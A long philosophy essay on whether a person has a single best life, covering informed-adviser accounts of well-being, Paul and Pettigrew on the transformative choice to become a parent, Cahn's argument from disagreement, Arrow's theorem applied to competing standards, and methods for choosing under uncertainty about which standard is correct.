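In another article from 1986, Railton wrote that what is good for someone must be something that would appeal to them to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. Otherwise, he said, our conception of that person's good would be "intolerably alienated". Philosophers often call this condition the resonance requirement, and *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) describes Railton's version as widely accepted.

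Resonance doesn't require a person to want the good already. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes Dave, who doesn't know that he would love a cat. Sobel likewise sees nothing alienating in a parent's advice to try a new food because the child might like it. The blunt friend is a harder case, because more information alone might not make sympathy attractive to her, and she might also need a different character.

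Rawls's grass counter, the gifted mathematician from the debate over objective lists, easily meets the resonance requirement because counting is his only pleasure. He already understands his other options, so a fully informed adviser could tell him nothing that would change his plan.

Rawls suspected that a man who counted grass might be neurotic and might be doing it to avoid other people. He also thought that people generally enjoy exercising their more complex abilities, so he would have been surprised to meet such a man. But if the man could enjoy nothing else and there were no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepted that a plan built around counting would be good for him.

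Railton is willing to accept similar results. He thinks we can criticise some ends as immoral or aesthetically worthless without denying that they are good for the person who has them. He considers it wishful thinking to rule out that some people may need unappealing things to flourish. A critic can still insist that the grass counter is missing something that would be good *for him*. The critic and Rawls may agree on every fact about the man's possible lives, in which case they disagree about the standard for judging them.

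Raibley presents a values-based theory that does without the fully informed adviser. On this theory, people do well by realising their values through their own activity. To value something, a person has to want, enjoy or love it over time, and see that attitude as part of who they are. The more important a value is to the person, the more they gain by realising it and the more they lose by failing. They need adequate information about the things they value, but they don't have to know what every possible life would be like.

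The theory gives little weight to passing urges, such as wanting to knock down icicles. It has trouble with people whose values conflict with their physical or emotional needs, so Raibley revises it to say that values should fit a person's fixed drives and emotional responses. If the grass counter identifies with his counting, the original theory favours the counting. The revised theory could count against it if he also had a fixed need for company that the counting left unmet. If he had no such need, the revised theory would probably lead to the same conclusion as Rawls's.

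### One life, several or none

Railton allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing. A person could then have more than one best life, which Railton regards as pluralism, not a problem. But equal appeal is a tie, and the small-improvement argument applies to the adviser's verdicts too. If the adviser still can't rank law and music after a small rise in the lawyer's salary, the two weren't tied, because the raise would have broken a tie. Missing facts can't be the reason either, because the adviser has them all.

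A person may also have more than one adviser. Raibley asks whether we should consult her at 18, 50 or 85, since her preferences may change with age even if her information doesn't. Sobel raises the same problem about the fully informed versions of a person at different times, and there seems to be no good reason to give one of them the final say. Suppose that the three advisers rank her available lives as follows:

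| Adviser's age | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Music | Law | Teaching | Failed music career |
| 50 | Law | Teaching | Music | Failed music career |
| 85 | Teaching | Music | Law | Failed music career |

One commenter on gwern's survey suggests treating two lives as incomparable when a person's informed selves disagree about them. Under that rule, the failed music career is worse than the other three lives, which are all maximal, but none is best. Under majority vote, Music beats Law, Law beats Teaching, and Teaching beats Music, each by two votes to one. Every life loses to some other life, so none is even maximal. We couldn't determine which rule to use by learning more about the lives.

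If every adviser puts the same life first, either rule makes it the person's best life, even if the advisers disagree about the rest. We can expect them to agree about Lonnie's milk, since one harmful effect settles the matter. They are much less likely to agree about whole careers that develop different tastes and values. They will probably reject the plainly worse lives and leave several others unranked. Even if they do agree on a best life, Raibley points out that the second-best may be very different. If Music is best for someone but she can't find an orchestra to hire her, Law may be better for her than a music career with less work and worse pay.

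## Becoming a parent: when a choice changes what the person values

Unlike the fully informed adviser, someone deciding whether to have a first child doesn't know what each of her possible lives would feel like. Having the child may also change the values she uses to judge the result. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) examines the usual advice to prospective parents to imagine life with and without a child and choose whichever seems better. To follow this advice rationally, a person has to give each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, and pick the option with the highest total. Rough figures are enough, but Paul argues that a childless person can't even roughly estimate the value of having a child.

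Paul compares the childless person to Mary, the neuroscientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what red looks like only when she first sees it. Until then, Paul adds, she can't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Looking after a niece doesn't solve the problem, because it involves neither the hormonal changes nor the attachment that come with having a child of one's own. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to base the decision to have a child or stay childless on what one expects parenthood to be like. She doesn't think either choice is wrong, and people may still have other grounds for choosing, including moral ones.

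Cautious rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but a person must already know how bad the worst outcomes are to apply it. In her book on the subject, Paul suggests choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this ignores everything else that matters about the outcome. Someone could just as easily escape the problem by considering only the moral value of having a child.

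### Ignorance and change

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's life, whereas having a child is usually transformative in both ways.

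With the first kind, there may be a fact about how good parenthood would be for her, but she can't discover it before she has to choose. The second kind changes what she values, which would be a problem even if she could foresee everything. She might know exactly how she would feel about each life, before and after the choice, and still not know which of those feelings should count.

A change in a person's values makes her best life harder to define only if her good depends on those values. For a hedonist like Bentham, a parent's pleasures and pains count the same whatever she thought of children beforehand. An objective-list theorist can also apply the same list before and after the birth. Both may not know how the parent's life would go, but each one's standard stays the same. On a desire theory, a person's good depends on what she wants, so becoming a parent can change the standard for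 judging her life.

### Lives that approve or condemn themselves

Suppose a woman can foresee how she would rate life with a child and life without one on a common scale. While childless, she prefers the childless life, but if she has a child, she will come to prefer being a parent.

| Who is judging | Childless life | Parent's life |
|---|---|---|
| Childless self | 7 | 5 |
| Parent | 4 | 7 or more |

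Whether or not she becomes a parent, her values will favor the life she has, so she will be satisfied with her choice. Her satisfaction can't show that she chose the better life, just as Parfit's lack of regret couldn't show that he had spent his evening in the better way.

She might also prefer whichever life she is not leading. Suppose that while childless she rates the childless life 5 and the parent's life 7, but as a parent she would rate them 6 and 4. Neither choice is stable, because after making it she would wish she had made the other. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) discusses the same pattern in a person who would prefer being unmarried if married, and being married if unmarried.

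Bykvist answers that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it, not by how she would have felt had she never led it. If we apply this to the years after the choice, we can ignore the parent's rating of childlessness and the childless woman's later rating of parenthood. In the first case, the childless life scores 7, so the parent's life is better if it scores more than 7. In the second, the childless life is better by 5 to 4, although she would spend it wishing for a child. Unstable preferences therefore don't rule out a best life.

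But this answer can conflict with her preferences, even when those preferences never change. Suppose that if she were childless, she would rate childlessness +2 and parenthood +4, and if she were a parent, she would rate parenthood −2 and childlessness −4. She prefers parenthood in both lives, so it seems better for her, yet she would dislike being a parent and mildly enjoy being childless. Parenthood would then be better for her than childlessness, even though parenthood would be bad for her and childlessness good. Bykvist warns in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if we let a person's preferences determine which of two lives is better for her and her desires determine whether either life is good for her.

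Pettigrew has a similar example in which the right choice seems obvious. The first menu comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, but its dessert is the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and its dessert is the chocolate ice cream. You would prefer chocolate after either pill, but you should still choose the first menu because you would love the dessert you got.

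### Weighting the selves

Pettigrew wrote his book after trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He proposes that a person should treat herself as a group of her past, present and future selves, with her present self deciding for the group as a chief executive decides for a company. She relies on her present beliefs about what will happen, but for each possible life she takes a weighted average of the utilities (numbers for how much a self values an outcome) of all her selves in that life.

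Suppose the parent would rate parenthood 8, and the childless self would go on rating childlessness 7. Let the present self have weight *w* and the future self the rest, leaving past selves aside. The totals are:

- Childless life: 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7
- Parent's life: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

Parenthood scores higher only if 8 − 3*w* is greater than 7, so the present self must have less than one third of the weight. The sum includes the present self's rating of parenthood, because her years before the birth are part of the parent's life too, but not the parent's rating of childlessness, because the childless life has no parent to make it.

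The threshold depends on how highly the parent would rate her life. If she would rate it 7, parenthood can at most tie, and only if the present self has no weight. If she would rate it 10, parenthood wins as long as the present self has less than three fifths of the weight. In the case where she would come to prefer the other life whichever one she chose, the present self favours parenthood, so parenthood wins only if that self has *more* than a third of the weight.

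### Where the weights could come from

One apparently neutral method is to weight each self by how long it lasts. Suppose the woman's adult values form at 18 and she would die at 80. If she would have the child at 30, the childless self has 12 of those 62 years, or about 19 per cent, and parenthood wins with a rating of 8. If she would have the child at 45 instead, the childless self has 27 years, or about 44 per cent, and parenthood loses, even though the ratings are the same. It isn't clear why the better life for her should depend on how long she held a view she is about to give up.

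Pettigrew suggests that a person may give more weight to the selves she is more closely connected to, though he doesn't think rationality requires any particular weights, including equal ones. Two selves may be connected because they share memories, beliefs or values, or because one made sacrifices for the other. A would-be musician who turns to physics, for example, may owe something to the earlier self who gave up time with friends to practise and study.

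He draws on Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman, retelling it with a young socialist count named Pyotr, who will inherit large estates and wants the peasants to have them. Pyotr signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. Because he fears losing his ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he does ask. People can normally release others from promises made to them, but Parfit thinks Anna should refuse because the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the person she made the promise to.

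The case is weaker evidence about Pyotr's own good, because Anna may have to keep her promise even if holding on to the land would make his life better. Many readers will approve of giving land to peasants, which makes it easier to side with the younger man. Suppose instead that a selfish young Pyotr had made Anna promise to block any generosity he might develop later. If it now seems that she should let the older man give the land away, our judgment has changed because of the merits of the two sets of values, since they differ as much as before.

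Giving less weight to selves with distant values can also, strangely, make parenthood the worse choice because the future parent would value it more. Suppose that a future parent who rates parenthood 8 has 70 per cent of the weight. Parenthood then scores 7.1 and childlessness 7. If she would instead rate parenthood 13, her values are further from the present self's, so her weight falls. If it falls to 20 per cent, parenthood scores only 6.6 and childlessness still scores 7. Pettigrew welcomes this loss of weight in another case, where a man can commit part of his pension to charity although his future self will want to keep the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks the man shouldn't have to give in, however strongly his future self objects. This way of weighting selves may be reasonable for deciding what to do now, but it is less convincing as a measure of which life is better.

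The recommendation also depends on when she applies the rule, because her childless values are closest to her before the birth and her parental values are closest after it. Defining a best life requires a single ranking of complete histories, but a rule that always favours the present self may rank them differently when she is 30 than when she is 50.

### Gladness and adapted preferences

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Elizabeth Harman has examined why this reasoning seems sound in some cases and not in others. In Pettigrew's version of the problem, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She should clearly wait, even though if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child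 and be glad she didn't wait and have a different one.

Pettigrew thinks that Deborah makes the wrong comparison. She imagines herself as the mother of the first child and asks which child that mother would prefer. She should compare how much that mother would value her life with how much the mother of the second child would value hers. He supposes that the two would be equally satisfied, so Deborah's present preference for the healthy child settles the matter. (The child's interests matter as well, but they aren't part of what is good for Deborah.)

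Pettigrew concludes that it is always a mistake to choose something because you expect to be glad you did, even when the choice is to go for a run. This seems too strict in the runner's case. Her values will be the same after the run, and she will know more about how it went, so her expected gladness is good evidence that running is the better choice. Deborah's expected gladness is poor evidence, because she would become attached to whichever child she had. Much of a parent's approval of parenthood may also come from attachment to the child.

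A similar worry arises with what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people come to want only what they can get. Pettigrew considers someone who could either reduce the oppression in the world or learn to be at peace with it. If we judged each life only by how it feels to the person living it, making peace might be better for her. Pettigrew can resist this conclusion by giving little weight to the self who has made peace, because that self's values are far from her present ones. But this weighting doesn't help us assess the preferences of a woman who has learned from childhood to expect no education. If she is content without one all her life, none of her past, present or future selves objects. To criticise her preferences, we need a standard outside them, such as an objective list or the judgement of a better-informed adviser.

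Parenthood differs from resignation because the parent may have had a good alternative and may have welcomed the change in advance. But welcoming a change doesn't guarantee that it is an improvement. Paul and Sunstein raise a related concern about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Pettigrew explains, people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) describes how film recommendations could also change viewers' tastes, making them like what an algorithm wrongly predicted they already liked.

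### Putting two selves on one scale

All these sums require the childless woman's 7 and the parent's 8 to be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining numbers from different scales to the mistake of averaging Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other.

We can measure one self's utilities by asking her about gambles. We set her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 60. Because the numbers 0 and 100 are arbitrary, this gives an interval scale for one self but no way to compare it with another self's scale. To align the two scales, we need two levels of value that both selves recognise, just as we can align two thermometers using the freezing and boiling points of water.

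One anchor isn't enough to compare the two lives, and neither is knowing that a point means the same amount to both selves. Even then, the parent's numbers might all be one point too high. Her 8 would be a 7 on the childless self's scale, and parenthood could no longer have the higher total. The shift matters because the parent contributes to only one total. If the same selves judged both lives, it would raise both totals equally.

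Pettigrew objects to using each self's best and worst outcomes as the anchors. If we did, a man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream, because it would now be further from the bottom of his scale. Ordinary pleasures don't work either. A parent may say she values chocolate ice cream exactly as much as before, but she means what it adds to her life. The whole outcome, eating chocolate ice cream as a parent, may now be worth more to her.

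Pettigrew's own solution measures a change in someone's values against the differences she used to see between outcomes. Looking back, a parent might judge that her rating of her present life has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between two other outcomes, such as a year with her closest friends and a year without them. A second judgement, about a different outcome, is then enough to put her earlier and present values on a common scale. This seems possible for someone who remembers her earlier values well, but she can make these judgements only after becoming a parent, too late to guide her choice. Before the birth she has to guess what they will be, and Paul denies that she can put herself in the parent's place well enough to guess.

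### What other parents can tell her

She could also ask people who already have children. Paul replies that she can't learn what parenthood is like from their descriptions, any more than someone can learn the taste of Vegemite from a description. But to make a rational choice, she only needs to know how much she would value it. Paul comes close to granting this when she says that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what values to assign, you could use them to decide, although she doubts that the duplicate could tell you what the experience was like. If a duplicate's report would be enough, reports from people who resemble you should be of some use.

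Pettigrew shows how such reports could be used in the calculation. Suppose that 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If she has the same chances of coming to hold each of these values, the expected value of becoming a parent is −3.6 + 1.8 + 1, or −0.8. If childlessness is worth 0 to her, she should stay childless, even though 70 per cent of parents give parenthood a positive value.

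But each parent in this sum has a separate scale, so the problem of anchor points returns. Suppose the unhappy parents use numbers twice as large as everyone else's for feelings of the same strength. Their −12 is then −6 on the common scale, the expected value rises to 1, and she should have the child. She can't use another person's −12 unless she can match that person's scale to her own at two points. Shared experiences may provide rough matches. If she and a friend have been through similar divorces and bereavements, and the friend says the first year of parenthood was worse than the divorce but better than the bereavement, she can place that year between the two on her own scale.

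Real surveys give less guidance than Pettigrew's figures. Paul cites studies from 1989 to 2013, many of which found lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home than among people without children. One found higher satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Pettigrew discusses Sarah Moss's objection that a person can't simply adopt a large group's average as her own probability. If about 0.7 per cent of all living people will die within a year, that isn't the right probability of death for a healthy 35-year-old. A prospective parent would need to hear from people who share her age, income, health and attitude to children.

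Paul also objects that anyone who decides this way ignores her own feelings. In her example, Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because the figures favour it. But Anne's dread is also evidence, so she should look for parents who felt the same dread beforehand. She could learn more about her own prospects from their reports than from the average. Paul suspects that even better data would be of limited help, because people can't know in advance which group they will belong to. That would leave Anne uncertain, but people often make rational choices under uncertainty. Villiger agrees with Paul that AI could not supply the missing values.

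Testimony can at best solve the problem of ignorance. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire. Your friend has already accepted, and he and Dracula's followers tell you to do the same. Even if they are telling the truth about how much they enjoy their lives, and you are sure you would come to enjoy yours as much, you would still have to decide how much weight to give the enthusiasm of people who like drinking blood, which you now find repulsive.

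## Two lives that people judge differently: whether disagreement leaves "best" undefined

A human and a vampire can agree on every fact about life as a vampire and still disagree about whether it is a good one. People disagree about ordinary lives in the same way, and the philosopher Steven Cahn thinks this is a reason to give up the idea of a best life. In *Maximizing Well-Being?*, a post on the Blog of the APA, he says that Parfit's question of what would make someone's life go as well as possible for that person is "misguided".

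His example comes from *Happiness and Goodness*, a book he wrote with Christine Vitrano. Pat is a tenured philosopher, highly respected as a scholar and teacher. Pat is happily married with two children, plays bridge and the cello, and spends summers in a modest house on Cape Cod. Lee never went to college and moved to a beach town in California to swim, surf and sunbathe. An inheritance pays for Lee's magnificent homes, luxury cars, travel and generous gifts to good causes. *Wasted Lives?*, an extract from the book, adds that Lee has had many romances but never married. Pat and Lee are both healthy and happy, and they treat other people well.

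According to Cahn and Vitrano, many philosophers think Pat's life is superior because they rate philosophy, the cello and raising a family above surfing, romances and luxury. Richard Taylor and Harry Frankfurt would say the two are living equally well. Taylor concludes that even Sisyphus, condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, has a meaningful life if he wants to roll stones. Frankfurt thinks devotion to what one loves is enough, whatever one loves.

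Cahn doesn't lay out his objection formally, but it seems to run as follows.

1. Well-informed people disagree about whether Pat's life or Lee's is better.
2. No neutral standard shows that any of them is mistaken.
3. If informed people disagree and no neutral standard can settle the matter, it is meaningless to call either life better.
4. So it is also meaningless to call a life the best.

Pat and Lee don't quite fit Parfit's question, which is about the lives open to one person. The same life could be best for Pat and dreadful for Lee. Cahn himself presumes that the answer would differ for each of them, which suggests that there is an answer. A better test is to imagine one person, an 18-year-old called Robin, who could become either a scholar like Pat or a surfer like Lee and would be equally happy either way.

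Cahn also applies the question to Pat alone. Pat might become president of a division of the American Philosophical Association, reach the top rank in bridge, or play Elgar's cello concerto with the Boston Symphony Orchestra. Cahn finds it hard to understand which of these would be best for Pat, since any of them could go wrong. Pat might forget the music halfway through the concerto, for instance. That possibility makes the best life hard to identify, but it doesn't leave "best" undefined. If Pat would forget the music, that disaster is part of the life that includes the concerto, and anyone ranking whole lives has to count it.

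### How deep the disagreement goes

People have different ideals. *An Infectious Silver Lining* reports a survey of almost 4,000 people in nine countries, in which between 50 and 70 per cent described their ideal life as happy and between 25 and 38 per cent as meaningful. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* reports that a substantial minority across several cultures prefer a psychologically rich life, with varied, new and interesting experiences. These differences aren't yet disagreement about any one life, because someone who wants a happy life and someone who wants an interesting one may both be right about themselves.

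The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several ways in which moral disagreements can be shallower than they look. Two societies that disagree about polygamy may each be judging it only for their own conditions. Opponents in the debate over the death penalty may disagree about its effects. These points apply to well-being too, and some of the people who rank Pat above Lee may be answering a different question from those who don't. Cahn and Vitrano treat "living equally well" and living "equally meaningful lives" as the same thing, and the views they report from Taylor and Frankfurt are about meaning. A philosopher could think Pat's life more meaningful without thinking it better for Pat than Lee's is for Lee.

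The two descriptions also stop partway through Lee's life, so readers who disagree may be ranking different complete lives. One reader may imagine Lee at seventy, still surfing with old friends, while another imagines Lee bored and alone with the cars.

Philosophers call a disagreement radical if it would persist even under ideal conditions for thinking. A much-discussed possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who attributed some kinds of violence in the American South to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris and his colleagues tentatively argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain why Southerners and Northerners differ on this. Critics reply that the people concerned may not have reflected enough on their moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no settled list of what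 counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking, so confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical seem premature.

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends objective moral truths but finds it "exceedingly hard to believe" that agreement on all the other facts would end moral disagreement. Disagreement about well-being would probably persist too. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could know everything about Robin's two possible lives and still rank them differently, so step 1 of the objection seems true.

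### The search for a neutral standard

Cahn's *The Variety of Good Lives*, on the Blog of the APA, describes Leslie, a contented department store salesperson who has two children, sings in a church choir, golfs badly and struggles with the daily crossword. Cahn complains that several philosophers would find such a life lacking. He reports that one of them, Neera Badhwar, might call it wasted if Leslie never seeks to understand important aspects of human life.

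Badhwar thinks there is a neutral way to judge between conceptions of well-being. In *Replies to my Commentators*, she measures them against the highest prudential good, meaning whatever is most final, most self-sufficient and most worth choosing for the person. She uses this standard because, she says, people thinking about their well-being have in mind the best life for themselves. Haybron asks why she doesn't settle for "just plain old well-being". Even if her test is neutral, it probably won't help Robin, because those who favour the scholar's life will also say that life is more worth choosing.

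But some comparisons are easier to settle. Cahn asks why knowing the history of philosophy is better than having vast wealth. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the standard answer that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. Hedonists and most list theorists can agree on that, even if they disagree about the value of knowing the history of philosophy.

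Cahn and Vitrano themselves argue about standards in *The Trajectory of a Life* (2025), where they reject Russ Shafer-Landau's claim that a life that begins badly and keeps improving is better than one that begins well and declines, even if both contain the same total happiness. They reply that this view understates the advantages of early success and overstates those of late success. Their reply is a reason to give up one way of ranking lives, and it could persuade someone who had ranked lives that way. If reasons like this can count against a standard, step 2 can't be true of every disagreement about lives, though it may be true of the scholar and the surfer.

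### From disagreement to no fact

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus made the same inference as step 3. He concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks bad what another thinks good. Enoch replies that many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we don't, but it doesn't follow that there is no truth about slavery, since the Greeks may have been wrong. The conclusion would follow if neither side were mistaken, but someone who believes in moral truths has no reason to grant that.

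In his more careful argument from relativity, J. L. Mackie claimed that differences between moral codes are easier to explain as products of different ways of life than as mostly distorted perceptions of objective values. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Cahn has a similar explanation for why philosophers think so highly of philosophy. He recalls a remark attributed to Xenophanes that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses.

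The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Mackie's explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts. Even if philosophers value knowledge because they have spent their lives on it, there could still be a truth about how much knowledge contributes to a life. We would have less reason to trust philosophers about it. Enoch also points to self-interest as a source of moral error. A professor who decided that Lee's life was better might have to regret decades of hard work, and Lee would have a similar motive to resist the opposite conclusion.

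Mackie's side can strengthen the argument with David Wiggins's principle that if something is true, people will tend to agree about it in favourable circumstances. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people would then be evidence that there is no fact to agree on. Someone who believes in facts about well-being can reply that we can discover some of them, such as that pain is bad, without being able to discover them all. But Enoch admits that moral facts we could never discover would be little comfort to a realist. Robin would likewise take little comfort from a best life that nobody could ever recognise.

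Cahn also thinks it would be intolerably arrogant to tell Leslie, "if only you had studied epistemology, your life would have mattered as much as mine". It would surely be rude to say this. But Enoch distinguishes reasons for not saying something from reasons for thinking it false, and arrogance is only a reason for not saying it.

Some realists allow that certain moral questions have no determinate answer. Broome similarly allows that it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. Enoch objects that this makes the problem worse, because if it is indeterminate who is right, everyone who holds a firm view is mistaken. His objection would not trouble Cahn and Vitrano much, since they want philosophers to stop ranking such lives.

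Disagreement is a stronger objection to a claim to *know* which life is best. Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. Suppose Robin is convinced the scholar's life is better for her, but a friend who is just as thoughtful and knows just as much about her thinks the opposite. On McGrath's principle, Robin doesn't know that she is right. Some philosophers reject the principle and think she may keep her belief. Even if the principle is correct, the scholar's life could still be the best for her, and she might one day find an argument that settles the question.

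### Best by a stated standard

A relativist holds that a life is better or worse only by some standard. In the simplest version, "better" means better by the speaker's own standard, so a hedonist who calls Robin's two lives equal and a list theorist who prefers the scholar's can both be right. The usual objection is that the two theorists then don't disagree, though they seem to. In more elaborate versions they do disagree, because they make opposed claims about the same thing, but the truth of each claim depends on the standard of whoever assesses it.

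Either way, "best" has a meaning once someone states the standard. "Best by the hedonist's standard" is as definite as that standard, apart from any gaps like the one between law and music. But there are far too many possible standards for a clear statement to be enough. If we judge lives by the number of blades of grass counted, Rawls's mathematician has an excellent life. Robin also needs a reason to care about the standard.

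She can rule out some lives without choosing a standard. Suppose she uses a unanimity ranking, on which one life is better than another only if every reasonable standard ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. Now add a third life, in which she surfs just as much but has a painful illness and loses most of her friends. Hedonists will rank it below the healthy surfer's life because it contains less pleasure, desire theorists because it frustrates more of her desires, and list theorists because it has less friendship, so she can rule it out. The scholar's life and the healthy surfer's life stay unranked against each other as long as at least one reasonable standard favours each.

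Brad Hooker's test gives a similar result for single goods. On his view, something is good for people if a life with more of it is always better than an otherwise identical life with less. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally* accepts his verdict that innocent pleasure, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy and friendship pass the test, but rejects his verdict that appreciating beauty and living morally fail it. Since the test compares only lives that are otherwise alike, people can agree that achievement and friendship both pass and still not know whether a scholar with more achievement is better off than a surfer with more friends.

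The unanimity ranking also depends on which standards count as reasonable. An ascetic who thinks suffering purifies people might prefer the life with the painful illness. If Robin counts the ascetic's standard as reasonable, she can no longer rule that life out. The more standards she admits, the fewer comparisons she can make. People may also disagree about which standards to admit, just as they disagree about Pat and Lee.

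### Letting the standards vote

When a unanimity ranking leaves too many lives unranked, a majority vote seems a natural next step. John Stuart Mill recommended something like it for pleasures in *Utilitarianism*. He held that people who know both of two pleasures should judge which is better, and that if they disagree, the majority's judgement is final.

Suppose that Robin could also have a life like Leslie's, and drop the assumption that she would be equally happy in all of them. What she most wants is a family and a choir, and what she least wants is academic competition. Surfing would give her the most pleasure and shop work the least. A list theorist looks mainly at knowledge, achievement and close relationships. The three standards might then rank her lives like this:

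| Standard | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list | Scholar | Shop worker | Surfer |
| Desire theory | Shop worker | Surfer | Scholar |
| Hedonism | Surfer | Scholar | Shop worker |

The scholar's life beats the shop worker's by two votes to one, the shop worker's beats the surfer's, and the surfer's beats the scholar's. The same circle appeared among the advisers aged 18, 50 and 85. Robin can't escape it by comparing two lives first and then putting the winner against the third, because the result depends entirely on which two she compares first. If she starts with the scholar and the shop worker, the surfer wins. If she starts with the shop worker and the surfer, the scholar wins, and if she starts with the surfer and the scholar, the shop worker wins.

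In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that majority voting is not the only rule with such problems. He considered rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. In its usual modern form, his theorem says that with two or more voters, and finitely many of them, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

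- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result whatever the voters' rankings are.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence:** how the combined ranking orders two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Here, standards take the place of voters. Independence is the least obvious condition, and a points system shows why it matters. Suppose that Robin uses five standards and gives a life two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three standards rank the scholar first, the shop worker second and the surfer third. The other two rank the shop worker first, the surfer second and the scholar third. The shop worker's life gets 7 points, the scholar's 6 and the surfer's 2. Then Robin learns that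 there will be no inheritance, so she can't live as the surfer. With two lives left and one point for each first place, the scholar's life wins by 3 to 2. Removing the surfer's life has changed which of the other two comes first, even though all five standards rank it below the shop worker's.

A life can be best even when there are several standards. Arrow proved only that no rule of this kind works for every possible set of rankings, and some sets cause no trouble. If all of Robin's standards put the scholar's life first, for example, it is the best life for her by every one of them.

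Arrow's conditions are also less compelling for standards than for citizens. A dictator among citizens is objectionable because other people's interests count too. If one standard is the correct account of what is good for Robin, settling everything by that standard wrongs nobody. Robin also doesn't need a rule that copes with absurd rankings, but this is of limited help because the rankings in her circle were all fairly ordinary.

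Robin could also avoid Arrow's result by giving up completeness and using the unanimity ranking, which meets all four conditions. Or she could drop Arrow's limit on what information a rule can use. His rules use only the order of the options, so they can't reflect that two lives are nearly equal by one standard and far apart by another. With scores on a common scale, she could add up each life's scores, as in the earlier example of achievement and companionship.

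### Choosing when unsure of the standard

Robin may believe that one standard is correct without knowing which. Philosophers have developed several methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and these methods also apply to standards of well-being. Suppose Robin is 40 per cent confident in the objective list, 35 per cent in the desire theory and 25 per cent in hedonism.

The simplest method is to follow one's favourite theory, the one that seems most likely to be true. For Robin this is the objective list, so she should become a scholar. She needs no common scale, but the result depends on how she counts theories. As the dispute with Hooker shows, list theorists disagree about whether appreciating beauty belongs on the list. If Robin treats the lists with and without beauty as two theories and gives each 20 per cent, the desire theory becomes her favourite and she should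 work in the shop. Her choice changes even though both lists put the scholar first and she is as confident as before that one of them is correct.

A second method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Robin scores each life by each standard, multiplies the scores by her confidence in the standards, and adds up the results. Suppose that she arrives at these scores:

| Life | Objective list (40%) | Desire theory (35%) | Hedonism (25%) | Expected score |
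|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Shop worker | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Surfer | 2 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 |

This method ranks shop work first. It takes account of how much is at stake by each standard, but it works only if a point of list value is worth as much as a point of pleasure or satisfied desire. If the list's points are worth twice as much, the scholar's life comes out ahead, 10 to 9.2. The problem is like that of putting a parent and her childless self on one scale, but slightly easier, because every standard here scores every life and Robin only has to know how large the units are. But neither the hedonist's theory nor the list theorist's includes a way to convert its units into the other's.

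The philosopher Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Robin's parliament of 100 has 40 delegates for the list, 35 for the desire theory and 25 for hedonism. If the delegates just vote on pairs of lives, the majority preferences again form a circle. The scholar beats the shop worker by 65 to 35, the shop worker beats the surfer by 75 to 25, and the surfer beats the scholar by 60 to 40.

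The advantage of a parliament is that its delegates can bargain. They might propose that Robin teach at a small school by the sea, raise a family and surf at weekends. If every group ranks this life second, it beats the scholar's life by 60 to 40, the shop worker's by 65 to 35 and the surfer's by 75 to 25. No standard ranks it first, so Robin would be certain that it isn't her best life, but she could still sensibly choose it because she doesn't know which of the other three is. The method still needs rules for bargaining, and different rules may lead to different compromises.

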